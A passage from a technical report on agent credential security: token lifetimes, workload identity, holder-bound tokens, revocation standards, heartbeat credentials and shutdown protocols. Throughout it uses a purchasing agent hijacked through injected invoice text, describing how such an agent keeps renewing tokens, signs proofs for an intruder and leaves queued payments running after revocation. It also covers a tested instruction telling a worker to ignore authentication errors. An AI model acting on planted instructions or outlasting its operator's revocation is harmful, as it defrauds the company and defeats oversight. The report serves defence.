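The assumption that the intruder can't renew the token matters more, because it fails if the intruder also copies the refresh token. The lifetime to look up in the table is therefore that of the longest-lived credential the intruder can reach. For the purchasing agent, that means the file-storage key and the model-service key, which never expire. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many toolkits for building agents guide developers to store such keys unencrypted in the program's settings.

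### Getting a credential without storing one

An agent that gets a new token every hour has to prove its identity each time. If it does so with a stored password, an intruder can copy that password. The usual solution is for the platform that runs the agent to confirm the agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues report that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as workloads (pieces of software with a particular job) rather than as users. Agents can therefore use existing identity systems for other software.

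SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads and giving them short-lived certificates. SPIRE is a program that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure, which would go like this for the purchasing agent on a machine in Amazon's cloud:

1. The operator registers the agent with the SPIRE server and lists properties that identify it, such as the user account it runs under and the location of its program file.
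2. A helper program on the agent's machine gets an identity document for the machine from Amazon and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon.
3. The agent asks the helper for a certificate. It needs no password for this.
4. The helper finds out from the operating system which process made the request, and looks up that process's properties.
5. If the properties match the registration, the helper gives the agent a certificate and the private key that belongs to it.
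6. The agent fetches a new certificate and key before the old ones expire.

By default, SPIRE's certificates last one hour and its tokens five minutes, according to Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can use it. The standard assumes that the platform keeps workloads separate enough that one can't steal another's credentials.

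Temporary cloud roles work similarly. Software on a cloud machine gets temporary keys for the machine's role from the provider's metadata service, which is reachable from inside the machine. Unlike SPIRE, this service doesn't tell individual processes apart, so other programs on the purchasing agent's machine may be able to get the same keys.

An agent can also use its role at one cloud provider to get access to another, instead of storing a key for the second. derivai's *Killing the credential* describes an agent on Amazon's cloud that signs a request with its Amazon role. Google verifies the signature and returns a short-lived Google token. Automated build systems, which test and publish software whenever a programmer changes the code, use the same kind of exchange. The build system signs a login token for each job, stating which code the job is for, and the cloud provider checks the token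 and returns temporary keys. Otherwise, programmers would have to keep a long-lived cloud key in the build system's settings.

These methods remove the stored secret, but the temporary keys they produce are often still bearer credentials, like the ones Zenity Labs copied from an agent on Amazon's cloud.

### Tokens that work only with a key

A holder-bound token is useless without a secret key that stays with the agent. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out one way to make such tokens, the standard RFC 9449. It relies on a key pair. The agent signs messages with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures but can't produce them. For the mailbox token, the procedure is:

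1. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it asks the issuer for a token, it attaches a proof. This is a short signed message with the public key, the address and type of the request, the time and a unique number.
3. The issuer checks the proof and creates an access token that names this public key.
4. For each request to the mail service, the agent signs a new proof, which now also includes a hash of the access token. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the token.
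5. The mail service checks that the proof is recent, that it matches this request and this token, and that its signature comes from the key named in the token. Otherwise it refuses the request.

An intruder who copies only the token fails at step 5. One who also copies a proof can at most repeat the same type of request to the same address for a short time, and a service that records the unique numbers can refuse these repeats too. But the proof doesn't cover the content of the request. A proof for the payment service would show that the agent was making a payment, but not the amount or the recipient. Fett and colleagues left the content out to keep the standard simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it.

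Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), use the encrypted connection itself. Normally only the service presents a certificate when a connection opens. Here the agent does so too:

1. The agent connects to the issuer, presents its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate in the access token.
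3. The agent connects to the mail service with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The mail service compares the certificate on the connection with the hash in the token, and refuses the request if they differ.

Tying a token to the agent's certificate takes more preparation, because the service has to ask for the certificate before it has seen the token. DPoP needs only an extra field in each request, so it is easier to add to an existing service.

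Google uses both methods for agents. Google Cloud's *agent identity overview* says that each agent gets a SPIFFE identity and a certificate valid for 24 hours. The agent's tokens work only with this certificate, and requests through Google's agent gateway also need a DPoP proof. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* calls stolen credentials "un-replayable" under this policy.

That is true only if the intruder can't also copy the private key. Since an agent can leak any file it can open, the operator needs to keep the key in hardware or in a software module that signs messages without releasing the key.

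### The agent hijacked in place

These measures don't stop an intruder who stays inside the agent. The agent's own software signs a valid proof for every request, including the one that forwards the contracts, and renews the token when it expires.

SPIRE's checks don't help either, because a hijacked agent is still the same process, running under the same user account and started from the same file. The planted text has changed only what the language model is working on, which the operating system doesn't record.

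Fett and colleagues accept this limit and treat the problem as out of scope. In their example, malicious code in a web page can have the browser sign proofs even if the key can't leave the browser. They think there is most likely no feasible defence at the level of DPoP, apart from keeping such code out. For agents, the equivalent would be preventing prompt injection, which no operator can currently guarantee.

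The intruder can even send the agent's signed proofs from another computer. The agent can sign them as needed while it is online, or sign proofs with future dates for use after it has been switched off. Fett and colleagues compare this to a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and uses them later from another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. A service can block proofs prepared in advance by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. Supplying a new value sometimes requires an extra exchange of messages. Without such values, the prepared proofs still stop working when the current access token expires, because nobody can prepare a proof for a token that doesn't exist yet.

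For an agent hijacked in place, the lifetimes in the table therefore understate how long an intruder can have access. If the operator stops the renewals at time t after the hijack, the intruder can continue until t + L at the latest, where L is the credential's lifetime. If the lifetime is five minutes and nobody notices the hijack for a week, the intruder has up to a week and five minutes.

Short lifetimes and holder-bound tokens still help the operator in this case. They make it much harder for the intruder to move out of the agent, which the operator can switch off. They also let the operator end access by stopping renewals in one place, even if some services are never notified of the hijack. But a person or an automatic check has to trigger that stop.

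### Conditions for renewal

One reply to the objection is to renew credentials only after a fresh check of the agent. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes SPIRE as working this way, with short-lived keys that depend on a continuing assessment of the software and its surroundings. The check can catch a hijack only if it covers something that the hijack changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists suitable reasons to withdraw access, including a changed prompt, poisoned memory, unusual patterns of calls and a detected injection. A renewal check that included these would be only as good as the monitoring behind it. The purchasing agent's fraudulent payment might look like any other payment, and it would probably go through before the next renewal.

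A system can also tie renewal to the task. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a broker that gives each agent a new identity and a token for one task on one run, within a limit set for the whole application. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) adds a hash of the person's original instruction to the token. An investigator can use the hash to match a token to an instruction, but not to tell whether a particular payment was what the person wanted. When an agent passes permissions to a helper, the helper's token can't outlast the agent's.

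If the purchasing agent handles invoices for twenty minutes each morning, task-based tokens would leave an intruder with no valid token for the rest of the day. However, the agent reads the planted text during those twenty minutes, when it has all its permissions. The broker also needs its own time limit rather than relying on the agent to report that the task is finished, since a hijacked agent could never report it.

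The operator can also keep the keys outside the agent and attach conditions to their use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adapts passkeys, which people store on their phones and computers and use instead of passwords. Hardware holds the agent's keys, and trusted software, rather than the agent, determines which service each signature is for. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and can be asked to approve individual actions. If an attacker hijacks the running agent instead of stealing its keys, only the mandate and the approvals restrict it. They are the most direct defence against this kind of hijacking for rare actions, such as a payment to a new account.

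### Heartbeats

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) makes helper agents' credentials depend on a regular signal from the parent agent that appointed them. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, containing the number of the current ten-second period. Each time a helper proves its identity, it must include a heartbeat and a signature from its own key. The service accepts the proof only if both signatures are valid and the heartbeat is at most three periods old.

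To stop the group, the operator stops the parent. The helpers then have no new heartbeats, and no message has to reach them or the services they use. The services need only the parent's public key and a clock, so this works even when they can't reach the issuer. The time that a helper can continue has an upper bound:

W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_max is the maximum age at which a heartbeat still counts (30 seconds), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the difference between the clocks. With accurate clocks, the bound is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. With a two-second interval between heartbeats, the bound was 8 seconds and the measured time was 7.8 seconds.

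Deochake also tested the design on agents running GPT-4o-mini in a simulated programming environment, with settings that gave a bound of 20 seconds:

- **Five workers.** After Deochake shut down their parent, workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls per second, so the heartbeats didn't slow the agents down, only ended their access sooner.
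- **An injected instruction.** A worker received an instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. With safeguards only in the agent's own software, it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it tried ten times and failed each time.
- **A stolen key.** An attacker with a copy of a helper's key and its heartbeat got in as long as the parent was running. Both the attacker and the real helper lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation.
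- **A larger group.** In a group of 49 agents on four levels, stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, at least in a small test by its designer. The advertised 90-fold improvement is less impressive, because it compares 40 seconds with the full lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

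Deochake states that heartbeats also don't detect a hijack, so the total exposure is the detection time plus the 40 seconds. If detection takes two days, replacing one-hour tokens with heartbeats shortens the exposure by about 2%. If a monitor raises the alarm after one minute and the operator responds at once, the same change cuts the exposure from up to 61 minutes to under two. Heartbeats are most useful to an operator that already has fast monitoring.

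A hijacked parent will keep sending heartbeats until someone stops it, so it would be safer to have them sent by a small program that never reads invoices or other outside text. An intruder who copied the parent's signing key could forge heartbeats until every service replaced the parent's public key. Deochake therefore assumes that protected hardware holds the signing key.

A company also can't add a heartbeat check to a mail or payment service it doesn't run. It could instead put the check in a broker like MiniScope's, which would block the agent's requests once the heartbeats stopped.

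### Load, outages and long tasks

Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. If 1,000 agents each hold five credentials, a one-hour lifetime requires about 1.4 renewals per second, a five-minute lifetime about 17, and a 40-second lifetime 125. Heartbeats avoid most of this work, because the parent signs one message per interval for all its helpers. Deochake calculates that sending heartbeats to 1,000 helpers takes only 16.4 kilobytes per second.

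Outages are a more serious problem. If the issuer fails, agents with five-minute tokens stop within five minutes, whereas agents with 24-hour certificates may be unaffected. An operator can't avoid this simply by choosing a better lifetime, because the services can't distinguish an agent whose issuer has failed from one the operator has cut off.

Heartbeats have the same weakness on a shorter timescale. A legitimate group freezes after about 40 seconds without them, which Deochake concedes is unacceptable for critical work. In a simulation in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. Preparing three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%, but prepared heartbeats can also keep a group running after its parent stops. How heartbeats are passed on can matter more than the loss rate. When each agent passed them to three random others, about 11%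 of agents never received any, while passing them to five reached everyone.

Accurate clocks become essential too. When the service's clock was 30 seconds slow, the measured window grew from 40 seconds to 70.

Long tasks often outlast their tokens. If the purchasing agent's cost forecast takes eight hours and its token lasts one, the job has to renew the token or fail partway through. Campbell and colleagues note that changing a certificate also invalidates the access tokens that depend on the old one, so the agent has to get a new token and try again. An interruption can leave work half done. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, it might pay it again the next day. Developers who run into these problems will be tempted to ask for an eight-hour token.

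Expiry also doesn't undo what a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that queued messages, reservations and scheduled jobs can take effect after the credential used to create them has ended. A hijacked purchasing agent with a five-minute token could still schedule a payment for next week.

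## Revocation and what it leaves running

Revocation ends a credential before it expires. A hijacked agent can keep renewing short-lived tokens, so the operator has to revoke the agent's credentials once someone notices the hijack. How well this works depends on how soon every service stops accepting the old credentials, and on what the agent has already started.

### Revocation and similar measures

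Several other measures look like revocation but end different things.

| Measure | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | One credential, before its expiry date | Tokens derived from it, and work that services have already accepted |
| Expiry | One credential, on a date fixed in advance | An agent that renews its credentials |
| Rotation | The old credential, once a new one is in place | A hijacked agent that receives the new one |
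| Disabling an account | New sign-ins and new tokens for the account | Tokens issued earlier, often until they expire |
| Cancelling a task | Possibly nothing, since it only asks the program to stop | The task itself, and any jobs it has started elsewhere |
| Killing a process | One program on one machine | Copied credentials, and jobs on other machines |

A cancelled task may still be running, and operators can easily miss this. Under the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out. Zhu and Wang explain in their study of long-running agents that a successful reply means only that the other side accepted the request or tried to stop.

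Rotation can go wrong if the operator does the steps in the wrong order. If the company replaces the purchasing agent's file-storage key and saves the new key in the agent's settings while an intruder still controls the agent, the intruder gets the new key too. The operator should first stop the agent, then revoke the old key, and then issue a new one only to a clean copy of the agent.

### Revoking an OAuth token

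Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way to revoke an OAuth token, known as RFC 7009. For the mailbox token it works like this:

1. The agent's software sends the token to a special address at the issuer, along with its own login details.
2. The issuer checks these details and confirms that it issued the token to this agent.
3. The issuer marks the token as invalid.
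4. The issuer replies with the code 200. It sends the same reply if the token was already invalid, because there is nothing left to do.

If the issuer replies with code 503 instead, the software must assume the token still works and try again later.

The effect of a revocation depends on which token the operator revokes. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but are only advised to support revoking access tokens. When an issuer that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate every access token that came from the same approval. When it revokes an access token, it may leave the refresh token valid. If the operator revokes only the purchasing agent's access token, the agent could therefore use its refresh token to get a new one a second later.

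The standard was written for simpler situations than a hijack, such as a user logging out or uninstalling an app. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it does not, in general, aim to counter token theft. The program that holds the token also has to send the request in step 1, and a hijacked agent has no reason to do so. The operator therefore needs its own copy of the agent's login details, or an administrator's page at the issuer where the manager can withdraw her approval.

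### Why a signature check misses a revocation

Step 3 changes a record at the issuer. Whether the mail service notices depends on the kind of access token it accepts.

A reference token is a random string that means nothing by itself. The mail service has to query the issuer to find out what it permits, so the issuer can revoke it by deleting its record. A self-contained token carries its scope and expiry date inside it, under the issuer's signature. The mail service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, reads the scope and date, and accepts the request without contacting the issuer. Revoking this token doesn't change its contents or invalidate its signature, so the service will keep accepting it until the expiry date.

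One remedy is to ask the issuer anyway whether a token is still valid, using the method described in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015). The mail service sends the token to the issuer, which replies with a field called `active`. If the field is true, the reply can also contain the token's scope, its expiry date and the program it belongs to. For a revoked token, the issuer replies `active: false` and should add nothing else, not even the reason. The service has to log in before it can ask, since an attacker could otherwise send guessed tokens to the issuer to find out which ones work.

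Checking a token with its issuer at every request creates a lot of traffic. If 1,000 agents each send the mail service one request per second, the service has to send the issuer 1,000 queries per second. Caching each answer for a minute reduces this to about 17 per second, but a revoked token can then keep working for up to a minute. Richer lets the service choose how long to cache answers and notes that highly sensitive systems can turn off caching altogether.

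The issuer can also notify the service when it revokes a token. This avoids the constant questions, but the message can get lost.

| How the service checks a token | How long a revoked token can still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry date only | The rest of its lifetime | The service never hears of the revocation |
| Asks the issuer at every request | No longer than the issuer takes to update its own servers | Heavy traffic, and work stops if the issuer fails |
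| Asks, then remembers the answer for C seconds | About C seconds, or the rest of its lifetime if that is shorter | A choice between traffic and delay |
| Waits for a signal from the issuer | The delivery time, or the rest of its lifetime if the signal gets lost | Both organisations have to set this up in advance |

A revocation may not reach even the issuer's own servers all at once. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for a period in which some servers have received it and others haven't, and ask implementers to keep that period short.

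Short lifetimes remain useful as a fallback for signals that get lost.

### Revoking everything at once

A request under RFC 7009 revokes one token, so the operator has to know which tokens exist. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that names a user instead. A company's security software could send it to every outside service that issues its own tokens. Each service must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. The service should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may be impossible for self-contained ones. Issuers can work around this by publishing a compressed list of revoked tokens for services to download.

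The sign-in requirement supports Premise 4, because an intruder with a stolen refresh token can't use it to start again. But if a hijacked purchasing agent acts under the office manager's account, the request also ends her own sessions on all her devices. The request covers only OAuth tokens, so the file-storage key and the model-service key would keep working.

A service replies with the code 204 when it has started revoking tokens, which may be before it has finished. It can send an optional second message once all the tokens have stopped working, and security software that must confirm this would have to wait for that message.

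Operators can't count on finding this feature. Parecki's proposal was an individual draft that expired in August 2026. It had no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes OAuth's standards.

### A signal from one organisation to another

The Shared Signals Framework is further along. The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body for identity standards, approved it as a final specification in September 2025, together with two sets of event types that organisations can send through it. One set, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes during a session, such as the session ending. The other, RISC, covers changes to the security of an account. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) applies to "human or robotic users", so CAEP can in principle cover agents.

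Suppose the purchasing agent signs in to the mail service through the company's identity provider, the system in which the company manages its accounts. Another company runs the mail service. A signal would travel as follows:

1. Before any incident, the two systems open a stream and agree which types of event it will carry.
2. The operator notices the hijack and ends the agent's session at the identity provider.
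3. The identity provider writes a security event token. Despite the name, this opens nothing. It is a signed message that a certain session has ended.
4. The identity provider puts the message in a queue and pushes it to the mail service. Alternatively, the mail service can collect its messages at intervals.
5. A receiving program at the mail service checks the signature, stores the message and acknowledges it.
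6. The receiving program looks up which permissions depended on that session, and tells the servers in front of the mailboxes to refuse them.
7. The agent's next request fails.

The framework governs the stream and the delivery of messages, but the mail service decides how to carry out step 6. This step is harder for agents than for people, because the message identifies a session, while the service may have recorded the agent's access under a different name. Researchers who built this chain with Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, had to write their own program to match sessions to agents' permissions.

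*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta, SailPoint and SGNL as supporters of the standards. Tulshibagwale co-authored CAEP and is SGNL's chief technology officer, so this is an advocate's list. It doesn't show which of these companies' products send signals, which receive them, or for which events. Keycloak can also send signals, but its makers still label the feature experimental.

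The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) is meant to settle what a product must do to work with others. Its July 2026 draft covers ended sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet a company's security rules, but a product need not support all three. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise the draft and start the public review again, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). For now, the company has to ask its mail provider whether it accepts a signal that a session has ended, and what it does in response.

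### Why receipt is not completion

In step 5 the mail service acknowledges the message, and the identity provider may then list the revocation as delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what can still go wrong. They divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender queues a signed message.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the message, or collects it.
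- **C3:** The receiver verifies and stores the message.
- **C4:** Every gateway (a program that checks an agent's calls before passing them on) has installed the block and confirmed it.
- **C5:** During a fixed period of observation, no forbidden action has taken effect at any gateway.

The paper calls a revocation complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold, because two cases can have identical records up to C3 and still end differently. In one, every gateway then installs the block. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails and the agent's next call gets through. Anyone who checks only the records up to C3 must give both cases the same verdict, and will be wrong about one.

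To measure the consequences, Liu and colleagues built the chain on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak sent the signals to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers counted the actual changes in a file store and a database behind the gateways instead of relying on the gateways' reports. After each revocation they sent 225 calls that should have failed, and all of them failed when everything worked.

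The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored every signal, but its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call changed a file or a database row. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused every call. Thirty rounds on one set of machines and thirty on another gave the same counts.

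The failure rate was about 50% because the experiment placed half the gateways behind the blocked connection, so it doesn't measure how often such a fault occurs in practice. The experiment does show that the identity provider can miss a fault in the last step, since it had recorded the signal as delivered.

Another test used an ordinary agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, that chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. The researchers revoked the agent's access after its first call.

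| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Calls after the revocation | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agents whose calls were refused soon gave up. A hijacked agent might be more persistent, and these agents completed only 4 of 60 tasks in the whole experiment. But retrying doesn't help an agent if the gateways refuse every call.

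Receivers can collect messages at intervals instead of having them pushed, but that doesn't fix this fault, because the sender removes a pushed message from the queue once the receiver has acknowledged it. A separate repair route does help. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways where an operator suppressed 20% of the deliveries, adding such a route left 0.9 wrongly admitted calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for gateways that regularly read a central log. At 50% suppression, the repair route needed more messages than the researchers had allowed for.

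A small company can't install monitors at its mail provider, but after a revocation it can check the provider's access log for requests accepted with the old token. If the log shows none after ten minutes, that is better evidence that the revocation worked than an acknowledgement is, though it too covers only the services that keep such a log.

### Work that outlives the token

Like expiry, revocation doesn't undo what services have already accepted, even if it reaches every gateway. By the time the operator acts, the purchasing agent may have left behind:

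- **Derived tokens.** The payment agent holds a token that it obtained by exchanging the purchasing agent's. If it is self-contained, it may work until it expires.
- **Queued messages.** The mail service may have accepted an email for later delivery. It checked the agent's token when it accepted the message and may not check again.
- **Scheduled jobs.** The forecasting job may start every month from a timer, with a cloud role of its own.
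- **Reservations.** A supplier may be holding goods that need only a confirmation.
- **Work at other providers.** A company that received a task from the agent may have passed parts of it on to others.

Zhu and Wang call anything of this kind a carrier if it can preserve or use authority after the program that created it has stopped. They give a counterexample to the idea that an operator can stop an agent by ending its task, token and process. The version below uses the purchasing agent.

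A supplier's ordering agent takes orders from a company's office manager and warehouse manager. A hijacked purchasing agent, acting for the office manager, reserves some goods and puts an order in the supplier's queue. The operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the purchasing agent's token, and sees its process end. All three observations are correct, but the queue has already accepted the order, so the ordering agent can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

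Shutting down the ordering agent would prevent the office manager's cancelled purchase, but it would also stop the warehouse manager's legitimate orders. If the supplier leaves the agent running without any other change, the cancelled purchase may still go through because the agent has the warehouse manager's permission. A solution has to stop the work that depends on one person's authority without stopping the agent's other work.

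### Cutting and fencing

The protocol that Zhu and Wang propose attaches a number, called an epoch, to each original grant of authority. In the example, the office manager's grant is in epoch 1, and every token, task and message that depends on it carries that number. To shut everything down:

1. **Cut.** The issuer retires epoch 1 in a permanent record. From then on, nobody can create or extend permissions under it. At the same moment, the issuer freezes a list of the services involved and of the messages in transit between them.
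2. **Fence.** Each service sets up its own barrier and refuses any action under epoch 1 that reaches it afterwards. The barrier sits at the last point where the service can still say no, for example just before the supplier turns a reservation into a purchase.
3. **Settle.** Each service accounts for everything that depended on epoch 1. It closes the work, or issues a receipt showing that it accepted the action before the fence. Work that has another valid basis may continue, but only after the service has formally moved it to that basis.
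4. **Reconcile.** The coordinator matches every message on the frozen list with exactly one outcome. The recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. **Decide.** A separate program checks the evidence and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent (nothing can still act under epoch 1), not quiescent, or indeterminate.

The fence is necessary because the revocation reaches services at different times, and work that an agent scheduled earlier can run without new permission. The reconciliation deals with work that the services' reports can miss even when each report is correct. For example, one service may report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and another may report that its incoming queue is empty just before that message arrives.

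For shared agents, the protocol records which combinations of grants are enough to authorize each piece of work. If either manager could have approved an order, the supplier can move it to the warehouse manager's current grant after checking that the grant covers it. If the order needed both managers' approval, it has to stop.

Zhu and Wang call the resulting state root-scoped quiescence. The system may still be active in this state, and the harm may remain. For example, a payment that the bank accepted before the fence stays paid, and the protocol only records it.

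*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with agents that copy or replace themselves. A copy that was offline during a revocation may return with a stored permission, and an operator who restores last week's version of an agent may also restore last week's permissions. Zhu and Wang propose checking every consequential action against a current record of revoked ancestors, and treating a restored agent as a new one that needs a new grant. This is relevant to ordinary agents too, because after a hijack a company will probably rebuild its agent from a backup, which may contain old tokens.

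### What 17 test cases can show

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol for long-running agents in 17 cases. They registered an expected outcome for each case, and all 17 results matched. In the seven most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an action, confirmed that it had received a cancellation, and still tried to carry out the action.

| What the controller had done | Cases | What happened to the late action |
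|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and set up the fence | 2 | Refused |
| Made the cut and set up the fence, then restarted the system or used a process with outdated information | 2 | Refused |

The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and work with a second valid basis. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

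A small suite like this, written by the protocol's own designers, can show that the protocol is precise enough to implement. The table also shows that the fence stopped the scheduled action, because the first three rows differ only in what the controller did after the worker had scheduled it.

However, 17 out of 17 can't be read as a success rate for real shutdowns, because the designers chose situations they had already thought of. Even if the cases had been a random sample of real shutdowns, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16% at the 95% confidence level. Everything also ran on local software, with no real mail service, cloud provider or bank, and the "actions" were entries in a file.

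The researchers' mathematical proof covers far more cases than the tests, but it holds only under stated conditions, including that the list of services is complete and that each service can set up a fence. If a service offers neither a fence nor a way to check what it is still doing, the correct verdict is "indeterminate". Most of the purchasing agent's services probably fall into that group today, since none of the standards described above requires a fence. The operator can still use the protocol as a checklist to check each service for scheduled payments, queued mail and running jobs.

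### Revoking one link in a network of agents

The ordering agent in the counterexample had two sources of authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out exactly who should lose access when the operator withdraws one link in such a network. They draw the network as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has delegated to. An agent is authorised as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the office manager. Revoking the link e in the graph G should then cut off

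T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which is every agent that was reachable before the removal of e and isn't reachable after it.

Suppose the manager has authorised a purchasing agent and a stock agent, and both have delegated to the same payment agent, which uses a receipts agent at another company. If the operator withdraws the link from the purchasing agent to the payment agent, T is empty, because the payment agent and the receipts agent are still reachable through the stock agent. Without the stock agent, T would contain the payment agent and the receipts agent.

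Common methods revoke either too much or too little. Revoking the payment agent and everything below it also stops work that the stock agent had properly authorised. A system that can revoke only within its own company will leave the receipts agent running even after that agent has lost all its authorisation.

When an operator withdraws several links during an incident, the program has to remove all of them before it computes which agents are still reachable. If only the link from the purchasing agent or only the link from the stock agent is removed, no agent loses its authority, but removing both leaves the payment agent without any. A program that computes the effect of each removal separately and combines the results will therefore revoke nothing. In randomly generated networks, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

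VERA lets each service check the result of a revocation for itself. Every company signs the links its agents create and a complete list of the links they have accepted. A revocation comes with a proof that contains an intact path for each surviving agent and the full list of incoming links for each agent that is cut off. The program rejected all 260 of the researchers' attempts to hide a surviving link from the proof. Checking a proof for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second.

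In workflows built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit, the researchers looked at 320 cases in which a link was withdrawn but the agent at its end had another source of authority. VERA kept the agent running in all 320, while the method that revokes everything below the link stopped it every time. Revoking only within one company missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effects should have reached another company. The researchers designed the workflows, so these results follow more from the definitions than from experience. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so the faults in the Keycloak experiment would affect it too.

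The definition can be too lenient for a hijack because it covers only agents that have lost permission, and a hijacked agent may have valid permission from several sources. If the intruder controls the payment agent itself, the operator should revoke everything that agent holds, whatever paths lead to it. Liu and colleagues likewise consider it appropriate to revoke a whole agent when someone has stolen its key. Their method suits the agents around the hijacked one, which may not be compromised. The operator should still check what the payment agent received from the purchasing agent before the cut, because a link can carry planted text as easily as a legitimate request.

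### Abuse and outages

A serious objection to making revocation easy is that a system able to revoke every credential within seconds can also stop a company's work that quickly, by mistake or because an intruder has gained control of the system.

An attacker who revokes a single token poses little danger. Lodderstedt and colleagues observe that an attacker who has both a token and the login details needed to revoke it could do much more damage by using the token. If the attacker revokes it instead, the user has to approve the program again, and the stolen token becomes worthless.

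That argument doesn't extend to a request that logs a person out everywhere. Parecki describes it as a new way to mount a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from working. He recommends that the credential used to send these requests permit nothing else, and that each identity provider be able to revoke only its own users' tokens. An attacker who misused such a credential would probably be noticed, because many users would lose their sessions in a short time.

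Attackers can also exploit automatic revocation. If a monitor revokes the purchasing agent's credentials whenever it detects planted text, a competitor can stop the company's payments every morning by sending an invoice that contains an easily detected instruction. False alarms would interrupt work too. At a company with 1,000 agent runs a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would cause ten interruptions a day, and somebody would have to reapprove the agents' access each time. After a few weeks, the company might switch the monitor off.

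It is best to make the automatic response easy to reverse. A broker that holds an agent's credentials can pause the agent's outgoing mail and payments at the first alarm, and a person can then decide whether to revoke the credentials. Wrongly delaying an invoice does the company little harm, while a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact work could pause until the gateways have confirmed a revocation, but they don't recommend one policy for every use. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital, for example, might do more harm by stopping than by continuing for ten minutes under supervision.

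A pause doesn't stop an intruder who has copied a key and is using it elsewhere. The operator then has to revoke the key at once and accept the interruption, so it should know in advance which work depends on each key. It should also keep the power to revoke away from the agents, since an intruder who hijacked an agent with that power could begin by disabling the monitor.

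## Verifiable identity for AI agents

To revoke a hijacked agent's credentials, the operator has to know which agent the intruder controls. A service that notices suspicious requests also has to know which agent sent them and who can stop it. But services commonly record an agent's requests in the same way as its user's, as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation. If the purchasing agent works through the office manager's account, the mail provider's log won't show which messages she sent and which the agent sent.

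A hijacked agent can give any name, so its identity is verifiable only if others can check it without relying on what the agent writes about itself.

### Four meanings of agent identity

People use "agent identity" for four different things, and a system can verify one of them without the others.

| Identity of | For the purchasing agent | Use after a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| The software | The language model, the program around it and its settings | Finding other agents with the same weakness |
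| The running copy | The copy that started at 9:00 this morning on the company's server | Stopping this copy and no other |
| The operator | The company | Reaching someone who can stop the agent |
| The person it acts for | The office manager | Ending what she delegated, including to helper agents |

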